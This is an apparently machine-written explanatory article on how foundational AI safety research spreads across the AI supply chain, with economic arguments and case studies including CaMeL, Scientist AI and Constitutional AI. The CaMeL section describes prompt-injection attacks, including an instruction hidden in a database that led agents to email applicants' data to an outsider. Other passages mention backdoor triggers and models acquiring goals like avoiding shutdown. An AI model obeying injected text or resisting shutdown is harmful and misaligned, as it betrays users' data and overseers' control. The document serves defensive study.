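# Spillovers from foundational AI safety research to the wider AI industry

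## What upstream safety research is and how its benefits can spread

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent accidents, misuse and other harms from artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns a single finished product, as when a company finds that its chatbot gives bad medical advice and corrects it. Upstream safety research works on the models, training methods and software components from which many companies build their products. An improvement there could make thousands of products safer, including those whose makers did no safety research. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether anyone has enough reason to fund the work.

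### The AI supply chain

Few companies build an AI product from start to finish. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by processing vast amounts of it. A second organisation, which makes the app, fine-tunes the model for the task by training it further on a much smaller set of data from two hospitals. If a third hospital then buys the finished app, its doctors may not know whose model they are using.

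The company that trained the general model is the upstream developer, and the app maker is the downstream developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a downstream developer as any actor that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's foundation model (a model that learns from broad data and can serve many purposes). Questions about how benefits spread are better served by a broader definition that also includes companies that embed a model unchanged and companies that borrow only a method.

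*OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press article from October 2024, describes a chain much like this one. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech-recognition model. A company named Nabla fine-tuned it on medical language and sold the resulting tool, which more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using. But Whisper sometimes produced sentences that nobody had spoken. Computer scientists found 187 such inventions in just over 13,000 clear audio snippets. One transcript contained a nonexistent medicine, "hyperactivated antibiotics". OpenAI warned against using Whisper in high-risk domains. Nabla knew of the flaw, said it was working to reduce it, and required clinicians to check and approve each note.

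So one upstream flaw became a problem for everyone downstream, and each of them had to deal with it separately. The hope behind upstream safety research is that fixes can spread the same way. If OpenAI repairs Whisper, the clinics, call centres and captioning services that build on it can all get the repair, but a company that downloaded the old version keeps the flaw until it switches to the new one.

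Real supply chains are more complicated than the hospital example. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) counts one organisation as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. An organisation can be upstream in one relationship and downstream in another, and some links form loops, as when data from an app's users is used to improve the model the app runs on. The paper maps relationships among about 9,700 organisations, using more than 13,000 public documents. The search began from 36 large model providers, so the map is densest around those companies, and it misses private deals.

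Many organisations work downstream because entry is cheap. Williams and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a model typically costs less than 1% as much as its original training. By early 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from just over 1,000 client organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023.

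### Foundational research and built-in safety

Foundational safety research is about how to make AI systems safe in general, while applied safety research is about making a particular product safe. An engineer at the app maker who measures how often the app invents drug names, and adjusts it until the rate falls, is doing applied work. Somebody who works out why speech models produce text when nobody is talking, and how to train any speech model not to, is doing foundational work. In 2024, Burke and Schellmann reported that researchers were not certain why Whisper invented text, though developers had noticed that the inventions clustered around pauses, background sounds and music.

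Statisticians have drawn a similar distinction between basic and applied research for decades. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to measuring research spending, defines basic research as work to acquire new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but with a specific practical aim. Read strictly, the definition of basic research excludes almost all AI safety research, since people enter the field to prevent harm. The manual's subcategory of "oriented basic research" fits better. It covers research expected to produce a broad base of knowledge for solving recognised problems, present or future.

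In a 1997 book, the political scientist Donald Stokes gave much the same thing a better-known name, use-inspired basic research. His model was Louis Pasteur, who studied microbes both to understand them and to fight disease. Much foundational safety research fits this description. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to work out what goes on inside a trained model. They aim for general understanding, and mostly hope to use it to catch dangerous behaviour.

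Foundational and applied research overlap in practice. The OECD manual warns against picturing a pipeline from basic research through applied research to products, because product development can inform basic research and basic research can lead straight to a product. For example, if a fix for one transcription model turns out to work on all of them, an applied project has produced a foundational result.

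Safety methods also differ in where they act in a system. Architecture-level safety comes from how a model or system is structured or first trained, while other methods add a filter or correction afterwards. For example, a speech model would have architecture-level safety if it learned in its first training to produce nothing during silence. A filter could do a similar job by deleting any sentence that falls in a silent stretch of the recording, but the model would still invent sentences, and a company that used the model without the filter would get the flaw too.

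This distinction also has a borderline case. After the first training, upstream developers commonly train a model further so that it refuses dangerous requests, such as requests for help in acquiring chemical weapons. This changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so every copy of the model includes the change. But it is still a correction made after the first training, and Williams and colleagues point out that a downstream developer could override it. "Upstream" therefore refers to who did the safety work, regardless of how deep in the model that work went. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream safety" broadly to mean everything model developers do about general capabilities, including tests, later safety training and guardrails, so architecture-level safety is only a part of it.

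### Who benefits and who pays

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether people can be excluded from using them. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the four combinations with international examples. An oil reserve is a private good because burning a barrel leaves less for others and the owner can deny them access. Ocean fish are a common good because they can also run out, but it is hard to keep anyone from fishing. A satellite network is a club good because it can serve another user without leaving less for the rest, but its owner can still exclude people. A stable climate is a public good because one country's enjoyment of it takes nothing from another's and no country can be excluded.

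AI safety involves several types of economic good. The computers, money and specialists that the research requires are private goods, as Blomquist and colleagues note, while the resulting knowledge often looks like a public good. A safer model available only through a paid service is closer to a club good. These distinctions matter because a company bears the whole cost of its safety research but cannot collect the whole benefit. The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow analysed this problem for research in general around 1960.

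Appropriability is the share of an invention's total value that goes to its inventor. For ordinary technology, this share seems to be very small. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated it for American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001 and called it "minuscule". *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts it at about 2.2% of the total gain. That figure is an average across products of every kind over half a century, not a measurement of AI safety research. It also doesn't show on its own that companies did too little research, since plenty of innovation took place in those years even though inventors received only about 2% of the gain.

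According to Nordhaus, the other 98% went mostly to consumers. This differs from a knowledge spillover, which is a benefit that others gain from research without paying those who did it. In *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, Griliches (1998) complained that the literature often confused two processes. In one, a buyer gets a better product for less than the improvement is worth, as in the computer industry, where customers received most of the gains because competition was fierce. In the other, one research team borrows ideas from another team's results. Griliches counted only the borrowing of ideas as a true spillover, and it need not follow trade. Camera makers and scientific instrument makers, for example, may buy little from each other and still learn a lot from each other's research.

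In the hospital chain, suppose the upstream developer finds a way to stop its model inventing sentences. The app maker gets a safer model and may pay more for it. A rival of the upstream developer reads how the method works, trains its own model the same way, and pays nothing. The app maker's benefit comes as part of a product, so the developer can at least charge for it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which the upstream provider earns revenue from both the model and the computing power used to fine-tune it. The paper's example is a pair of firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data.

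The distinction is less clear when it comes to incentives. A customer who gets a much safer model for a slightly higher price receives value that the developer could not charge for, and this weakens the developer's reason to do the research, just as copying does. But the case for outside funding is strongest where knowledge leaks to rivals, because the developer may not be selling anything to those who benefit.

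### How a safety advance travels

A safety advance can get from the organisation that made it to others by at least five routes.

- Downstream developers inherit model weights. Whatever the upstream training put into the weights, good or bad, is where the app maker starts. Hopkins and colleagues tested a version of this with fairness. When they made an upstream model satisfy certain fairness criteria, models built on it faced a different trade-off between fairness and performance, even if the downstream developer defined fairness in another way.
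- Developers share tools and default settings. Many teams train, store and test models with the same free software. If its makers choose a safe default, a team that never thinks about the matter gets the safe option.
- Researchers publish methods. Blomquist and colleagues observe that open papers and open-source code have been the norm in AI safety, and that advances in interpretability or robustness tend to reach the whole field in the end, even where intellectual property rules hold them back for a time.
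- People change jobs. An engineer who has made a method work knows things about it that the paper leaves out, and takes them along to the next employer. Cen and colleagues include movements of talent in their map for this sort of reason: staff are one of the inputs that pass between organisations.
- Customers and regulators apply pressure. A hospital can refuse to buy an app that invents medicines. A law can demand safeguards from everyone at once; the EU's AI Act, for instance, requires providers of general-purpose models to make documentation available to certain users, and requires model evaluations from the providers whose models pose the greatest risks.

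Recipients need different skills and resources to benefit from each route. An app maker can use safer weights or a safer default without understanding either. A published method is only useful to a company with the staff and computing power to apply it, and most downstream developers do not train models from scratch. Methods and job moves therefore probably matter most for spillovers between upstream developers, and weights and tools for spillovers from upstream to downstream. Pressure from customers or rules can give a company a reason to seek know-how, but does not supply it.

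All five depend partly on the safety tax, or alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer. A method with a high safety tax may spread slowly or not at all, even if it is free to use. People who don't care about safety may still adopt a safe default if it also runs faster.

### Four positions

Advocates of more funding for foundational safety research argue that its advances spread to the many developers who build on others' models and methods, and that markets therefore fund too little of it.

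Others expect AI companies to fund and share the research themselves, because they need products that customers trust. If this happens, outside money mostly displaces spending that would have happened anyway, an effect called crowding out.

A more hostile view is that safety research speeds up AI development or leads people to take more risks with it. The first effect is a capability spillover, a gain in what AI systems can do that results from work meant to make them safer. Blomquist and colleagues consider it a serious difficulty for any plan to share safety research freely, since some safety measures may advance capabilities and others may require advanced capabilities to work. The second effect is risk compensation, as when a hospital stops checking its transcripts because the new model makes fewer mistakes.

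The remaining position is that safety built in upstream does not hold downstream, either because later fine-tuning weakens it or because safety depends on how people use a system. McDermid and colleagues, who come from traditional safety engineering, give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so it must limit the force it uses. In a factory the people in danger are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. Car makers have a formal procedure for certifying a part as safe without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One of the three researchers advised on such a case, an electric motor that might drive one wheel or a whole axle, where analysing every possible use proved harder than analysing one actual car.

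## The argument that safer designs spread from a few developers to many

Advocates of foundational safety research expect improvements to shared models to spread as widely as flaws like Whisper's do. By the end of 2023, 18,000 organisations were using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models. If each had to spend one engineer-week defending its product against the same attack, the work would total about 350 engineer-years. A fix in the shared model could save most of that work.

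Anthropic uses a version of this argument to sell its models. Its brochure for business customers, *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, describes how the delivery company DoorDash built a customer-service system on Anthropic's model Claude in eight weeks. The brochure credits Claude's handling of invented facts, malicious instructions and abusive language with helping to halve the development time. This is the kind of saving that advocates have in mind, but the brochure is sales material and offers no comparison to check the figure against.

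They also point out that a safeguard every developer must configure will fail wherever somebody configures it badly or forgets to configure it, while a design that is safe by construction depends less on its users. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces FIDES, a security feature that falls between the two. FIDES stops an AI system from taking sensitive actions based on data from outsiders, but only if the developer has labelled that data as untrusted. It treats unlabelled data as trusted. Microsoft has asked users whether it should reverse that default, so that developers who forget to label data would get the safer behaviour.

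Researchers published three designs in 2025 that could spread from a few developers to many. Companies already ship systems related to one of them, CaMeL. Of the other two, weight-sparse transformers are a laboratory tool and Scientist AI is still mostly theory.

### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from decisions

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email or send files. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will process. For example, an email might contain an instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the email as a single stream of text. According to the programmer Simon Willison, there is no known reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that stream and safely process the rest (Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers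 a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

Developers can train models to resist hidden instructions, and the newest models resist most of them. Willison objects that attackers look for the exceptions. If a defence stops 99% of attacks, and each attack succeeds or fails independently, somebody who tries 100 has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, changes the system around the model rather than the model itself. It builds on a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

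1. A planning model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: fetch the email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter hands the text to a separate reading model that has no tools. The reading model returns an address. The planning model never receives the email.
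4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes an extension of the design, explains that the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. Bob's address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted.
5. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy might allow messages to known contacts and require the user's approval for any other address.

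In CaMeL, a malicious email cannot add a step to the plan, because the planning model wrote the plan without seeing the email. It can still corrupt a value, for example by getting the reading model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The tags and policies exist to catch this, but much of that protection depends on somebody writing the policies and keeping them up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about asking ordinary users to do this. Frequent requests for approval also wear people down until they agree to everything.

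*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested the design on five language models run in small teams of agents, with 949 attempted attacks per model and no extra policies. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. For GPT-4.1 the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 is probably not immune, since attacks that adapt to the defence have broken every frontier model covered in large-scale tests. But a developer who looks only at this benchmark would see little reason to add CaMeL to the newest models.

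CaMeL's protections considerably reduce an agent's performance. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, they cut the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code for data it will never receive, so developers must describe the format of every tool's output in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies tasks that CaMeL cannot do at all because the untrusted data itself specifies what to do, as when a user asks an agent to carry out whatever a landlord requests by email.

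Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that agents that are secure individually can be insecure when combined, which matters because downstream developers often combine parts from several suppliers. They linked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the applicant database passed through the coordinating agent and reached the messaging agent as part of its orders. The messaging agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending untrusted data between agents through a separate channel, which stopped every attack in their tests but reduced task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

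By late 2026, CaMeL had a documented but partial influence on products. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a safeguard in Google's browser that was "inspired partially" by CaMeL and the two-model pattern. A separate model vets each action Chrome's agent proposes, using only a description of the action, not the web page itself. But the agent's main planning model does read the page, and the vetting model can make mistakes. Google kept the isolation but dropped the fixed plan that gives CaMeL its guarantee. Chrome and DeepMind belong to the same company, so this is weak evidence that safer designs spread between rivals.

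Microsoft's FIDES is closer to the original CaMeL design. It labels data, checks the labels before a tool runs, and can send untrusted text to a second model without tools. But Microsoft traces FIDES to its own research, Costa and colleagues' *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, and the two companies may have drawn on the same older ideas from computer security. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature that developers must switch on. The clearest case of transfer is Ilia Shumailov, a co-author of the original CaMeL paper, who now works at a start-up that builds agents on the two-model pattern.

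Companies that want the full design have more work to do. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security vendor, note in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) that CaMeL assumes the user's request is trustworthy and does not address side channels, the indirect signals through which a system can leak information.

### Weight-sparse transformers: networks that people can read

Most of a language model's weights link one part of the network to another. In an ordinary "dense" model, nearly all the weights are nonzero, and researchers can rarely tell what a given neuron does. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about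 one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections cannot share its job among hundreds of others, so training tends to produce small groups of connected neurons with recognisable functions.

The team trained its models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected components, that could still perform it. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models of similar ability. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later component carries that information to the place where the closing mark belongs.

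Researchers predicted a mistake in a sparse model by reading one of its circuits. The model tracked how deeply it was inside nested lists by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to close too few brackets, which it did. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary dense models of similar ability, so in this case a finding from a sparse model also applied to dense ones.

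Gao and colleagues measured how small the circuits are, not a reduction in harm. Using those circuits to catch dangerous behaviour in a capable model would be a further step. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues consider it unlikely that such models will ever reach the frontier. No company is going to build a competitive chatbot this way, so the design would have to spread as a research tool.

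Weight-sparse transformers have spread to some extent. OpenAI released the weights and code for its models, and by July 2026 other researchers had reused one of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of that model's surviving weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. Gao and colleagues also suggest a cheaper way to apply the approach to commercial models. They trained "bridges" that translate between a sparse model and an existing dense one, and used them to change the dense model's choice of quotation mark. A frontier developer might use a bridge to study one narrow behaviour, such as deception, and leave the rest of the model unexplained. So far the evidence for bridges comes from small models and two simple tasks.

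### Scientist AI: a predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build a different kind of AI system. Companies usually train a language model to imitate human writing and then reward it for answers that people like. Bengio thinks both steps can give a model goals that nobody intended, such as avoiding shutdown. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which only estimates how likely statements are to be true.

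*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a pipeline that first rewrites the training data so that claims become facts about who claimed what. "The earth is flat" becomes "this author wrote, on this date, that the earth is flat". The predictor then has to account for why the author wrote it, and the truth of the claim is only one possible explanation. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign given certain starting assumptions and the data.

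Training must also exclude feedback from the predictions' effects on the world. Suppose a developer scored a predictor on its published forecasts of bank failures. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a panic that makes it fail, so the scoring would favour predictors that cause the events they forecast. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data and receive no such feedback. In use, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and surrounding software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

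The formal safety argument comes down to one inequality:

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training score, and C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because training never rewards such a pattern. Both claims are plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a real system, and without them the inequality gives little assurance. The proof also does not cover misuse, honest errors, prompt injection or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. The paper gives requirements for the crucial step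 of rewriting the data, but no finished algorithm.

There is no measured safety gain yet, and the safety tax is uncertain. LawZero says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", but that leaves out the cost of computing power. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that the long-term plan involves training the system from scratch. Bengio has also said that the monitor must be at least as smart as the agent it watches (TRT World, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). Taken literally, this means a company monitoring a frontier agent would need access to a second frontier-level system.

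No developer other than LawZero had documented using Scientist AI by late 2026. LawZero plans to spread it by starting with a guardrail that attaches to existing models, and hopes to work with companies such as the Canadian developer Cohere (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). Canada and Germany have committed C$300 million to LawZero (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). A guardrail is much easier to adopt than a new way of training, but it would act as a filter and would not build safety into the model's architecture.

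### How Constitutional AI spread

Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022, so other developers have had several years to copy it. At the time, companies made models less harmful mainly by training on human feedback, which meant paying people to compare large numbers of answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a model for much of that work. They had it criticise and revise its own answers to harmful requests using a short list of written principles, then fine-tuned it on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle, and these choices replaced human judgements of harmfulness in a further round of training. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models to ones trained on human labels for harmfulness.

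Google researchers soon tested the broader technique of training on AI feedback, including as a way to make a model's answers less harmful. In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) found that human raters judged 88% of the resulting model's answers harmless, against 76% for a model trained on human feedback.

Developers have also used methods from safety research for purposes other than safety. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), at Hugging Face, used GPT-4's ratings of other models' answers to train Zephyr, a small open model. They wrote that they were aiming for helpfulness and did not consider safety. In 2024 Hugging Face published *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*, a recipe and dataset for applying Anthropic's method to open models. The team used the recipe to make a model refuse harmful requests, then used it with different principles to imitate the sarcastic style of Grok,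 xAI's chatbot.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the clearest commercial example. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) names Constitutional AI as a source of feedback on open-ended questions, where no program can check the answer. The model's own votes served as the feedback, and DeepSeek reported large gains on subjective evaluations. The passage presents the method as a way to improve answers in general, though DeepSeek may well have trained for safety in other ways.

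The technique probably spread because it is useful to people with no interest in safety. AI feedback is cheaper and faster than human feedback, and the principles can describe any behaviour a developer wants. Counting the companies that use it would therefore overstate the influence of Anthropic's safety work. It would be better to count the companies that wrote principles about harm and check whether their models became less harmful as a result, but public reports rarely give enough detail to do this.

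### Small models as public stand-ins

Outside researchers cannot inspect the weights of most frontier models, which limits how much they can help developers make those models safer. In *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose a law requiring companies to publish a small version of each frontier model within one to three months of deploying it. The small version would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, chiefly its weights). The company would train it on the same data as the large model and refine it using the large model's outputs. Anybody could then look for flaws in the small model and ways to fix them, and the company could apply the findings to the large one.

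Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, put the cost at $92,759 for a model with 8 billion parameters, or about 0.1% of a frontier training budget. That looks far too low. They allow 5,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) for the main training, while Meta's model card for Llama 3 8B, an open model of the same size, lists 1.3 million. At the proposal's price of about $12 per GPU-hour, 1.3 million hours would cost $16 million. A frontier company could still afford that, but the expense would no longer be trivial.

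The larger question is whether findings on small models transfer to larger ones. The direct evidence concerns steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity that shift its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers planted a backdoor in models so that a trigger phrase set off bad behaviour. A steering vector found in a model with half a billion parameters, once translated for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion, cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to under 5%. One of the proposal's four authors also worked on that experiment. A separate team moved steering vectors from Llama models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where they worked about as well as vectors made for that model.

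These results are encouraging, but the largest jump in model size is only eightfold, from 1 billion parameters to 8 billion. Under the proposal, the frontier model would be 20 to 200 times as large as its analog, and Upadhyay and colleagues describe no experiment that transfers a steering vector across such a gap.

They also cite an OpenAI experiment in which a small model's labels supposedly let GPT-4 recover over 90% of its performance. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the result more modestly, reporting that GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, on language tasks. Some safety problems also change with model size. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that planted backdoors were most persistent under standard safety training in the largest models. A researcher who had tested only a small model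 could have concluded that the training worked.

Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours may appear only at frontier scale and that the research on transfer is young. Analog models could still be a good source of hypotheses if the company repeats each important test on the full model. The public would then get the knowledge but still rely on the company to confirm it.

### What diffusion requires

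A safer design has to get through several stages to reach most products, and losses at each stage compound. If half of developers can obtain it, half of those find it worth adopting, and half of those keep it working, it protects the products of one developer in eight.

A safer design can spread only after someone publishes it or builds it into something reusable, such as model weights, a software library or a default setting. A paper was enough for DeepSeek, which trains its own models, but most downstream developers would need something reusable. The form also affects which parts of a design others adopt. Chrome, for example, adopted CaMeL's isolation without its fixed plan.

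The design must also benefit the adopter itself, not just society, by enough to outweigh its expense and any lost performance. A bank might accept a 13-point drop in completed tasks for an agent that moves money, but a company whose agent recommends restaurants might not. Constitutional AI had the great advantage of saving money. Compatibility with existing products matters as well. Safetensors, a file format that stores model weights without executable code, is much easier to adopt than CHERI, a processor design that blocks many memory errors but needs new chips. The performance loss can also shrink over time. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, stronger models generally lost less performance under CaMeL.

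Finally, the protection has to survive what downstream developers do to it. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, which is one reason some researchers prefer to filter dangerous material out of the training data. CaMeL does not depend on refusals, but a developer can defeat it without any retraining by letting one agent pass another a message that contains untrusted text.

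## The argument that markets pay for too little foundational safety research

Advocates of outside funding doubt that companies will spend enough on inventing safer designs. Their reasoning closely follows Nelson's and Arrow's arguments about scientific research in general.

### A method worth $80 million that nobody funds

Suppose a method for making AI agents safer would cost $10 million to develop. Twenty developers could use it, and each would gain $4 million through fewer accidents and less engineering work. The total value would be $80 million, for a net gain to society of $70 million. But if one of the 20 had to pay for the work and the other 19 could copy the method for free, that developer would spend $10 million to gain $4 million, so it would not do the work.

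The inventor could cover its $6 million shortfall by collecting about 8% of the $76 million that the other developers gain. That is a licence fee of about $316,000 per developer for something worth $4 million to each. But the inventor may struggle to collect that much. If it collected only 2.2% of the others' gain, to borrow Nordhaus's average for American innovation, it would receive $1.7 million and still lose money.

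Large spillovers don't always lead to underfunding. If the method cost $3 million, the inventor would develop it for its own use and the other 19 would benefit anyway. Without licence income, underfunding affects only methods that cost between $4 million and $80 million. The division of the benefit also matters. A company with half the market would get half the benefit, or $40 million, so it would be willing to pay the whole $10 million itself. The argument is therefore stronger for methods that help thousands of small downstream developers a little than for methods that mainly help a few very large companies.

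### Nelson and Arrow on research in general

Nelson's 1959 paper *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* explains that basic research is especially likely to go unfunded because its results are hard to predict and often useful to someone other than the company that paid for them. Nelson's example is Louis Pasteur's work on chicken cholera. Pasteur accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of the disease, and they recovered. When he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, they stayed healthy, and he began investigating why. If a poultry company had paid for this work, it would have ended up with a discovery about immunity that was mostly valuable outside the poultry business.

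Nelson concluded that companies with many different products have the most reason to fund basic research, since they are more likely to have a use for whatever they discover. He also thought that long delays would discourage companies from funding it. The forum post *R and D is a huge externality* partly answers this by arguing that an owner who plans to sell the company soon still cares about its distant profits, because the buyer will pay for them. But this only applies to profits that the company will eventually collect, not to benefits that go to rivals.

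Companies fund some basic research, and Nelson took this as a sign that society should fund more. A company keeps spending until the last dollar brings it about a dollar of benefit. If the research also helps others, that last dollar brings society more than a dollar of benefit, so further spending would be worthwhile. By this logic, the safety research that AI companies already publish supports the case for outside funding. The argument depends on public and corporate research being interchangeable and on public research costing no more. Nelson acknowledged that the two are not really interchangeable, so the conclusion does not strictly follow.

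Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, attributed markets' underinvestment in research to three features of information: uncertainty, indivisibility and the difficulty of owning it.

Uncertainty matters because companies cannot insure themselves against failed research. An insured company would have little reason to succeed. Large companies can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution. Suppose the method in the worked example has one chance in four of working. Its expected value is still $20 million, twice its cost, but the inventor's own expected gain falls to $1 million. To break even, the inventor would now have to collect 47% of the others' expected gain instead of 8%.

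Arrow's term "indivisibility" means that the method costs $10 million to develop whether one developer uses it or 20 do. An extra user costs almost nothing, so the ideal price is close to zero, and any higher price may keep out somebody who would have benefited. But the inventor earns nothing at a price of zero, so a market has trouble both rewarding the inventor and spreading the invention as widely as possible.

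Information is also hard to own and sell. Buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Using an invention reveals part of it, and employees take what they know to their next job. Arrow doubted that patents could solve this. Suppose tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that purpose owes the discoverer something, as does an inventor who tests related metals because of the discovery, and anyone who benefits from that inventor's work. No patent system could keep track of all these debts. Arrow expected the problem to be worst for basic research, because its main users are other researchers. He concluded that governments or other nonprofit bodies would have to finance research.

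Nelson thought a monopolist might be better placed to fund basic research, because it could store a finding until it became useful. But Arrow pointed out that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention. If it already earns $10 million and would earn $14 million with a major invention, its reward is $4 million. An outsider who licensed the same invention to a competitive industry could collect the full $14 million. This calculation assumes that the outsider can collect royalties, which is difficult for a safety method that others can copy from a paper.

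In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson stood by most of the original paper but admitted a mistake about patents. He had assumed that nobody could patent scientific findings, but courts had since upheld patents on things like isolated genes and purified proteins. Nelson thought this was bad for science because progress needs many people with competing ideas, and some patent holders had shut out rival researchers. An AI company that patented a basic safety technique might recover its costs but slow everyone else's safety work.

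### Why safety may fare worse than other research

Customers notice when a model is faster or more accurate, and will pay for it. Safety is often harder to sell, partly because buyers cannot easily observe it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews economic models in which companies take less care when customers know less about a product's safety. Trout thinks this problem is worse for some AI risks than for others. Public tests show how often chatbots invent facts, and reviewers document bad code at length, but a business that builds a model into its operations will find it much harder to foresee the consequences. Rare failures must be the hardest to see, because a model with a one-in-a-million chance of doing something disastrous looks just like a safe one in a demonstration.

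Much of the harm also falls on people who never bought an AI product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that help people make intimate images of others without their consent. Suppose the $10 million method would also prevent $100 million of harm to outsiders. Its total value would rise to $180 million, but the 20 developers would still gain only $80 million, even if they cooperated perfectly. Licences and joint ventures can solve the problem of copying, but they don't reward developers for preventing harm to outsiders. Liability law can help by making developers pay for the harm they cause.

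Liability has a limit, though, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion could cause an accident that does $500 billion of damage. A method that lowers the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points is worth $500 million to society but only $50 million to the company. Trout cites strong evidence that this limit affects how companies handle environmental hazards. But the owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits, so a company whose main fear is ruin through an accident may even take too much care. Trout doubts that this applies to frontier AI, where many developers are making enormous losses and probably worry more about falling behind.

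Supply chains may make underinvestment in safety worse. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds, in a formal model, that an upstream provider may invest too little because it is not fully paid for the value its safety work creates, although competition tends to push downstream companies toward investing more.

### Trout's case for an undersupply of exploratory work

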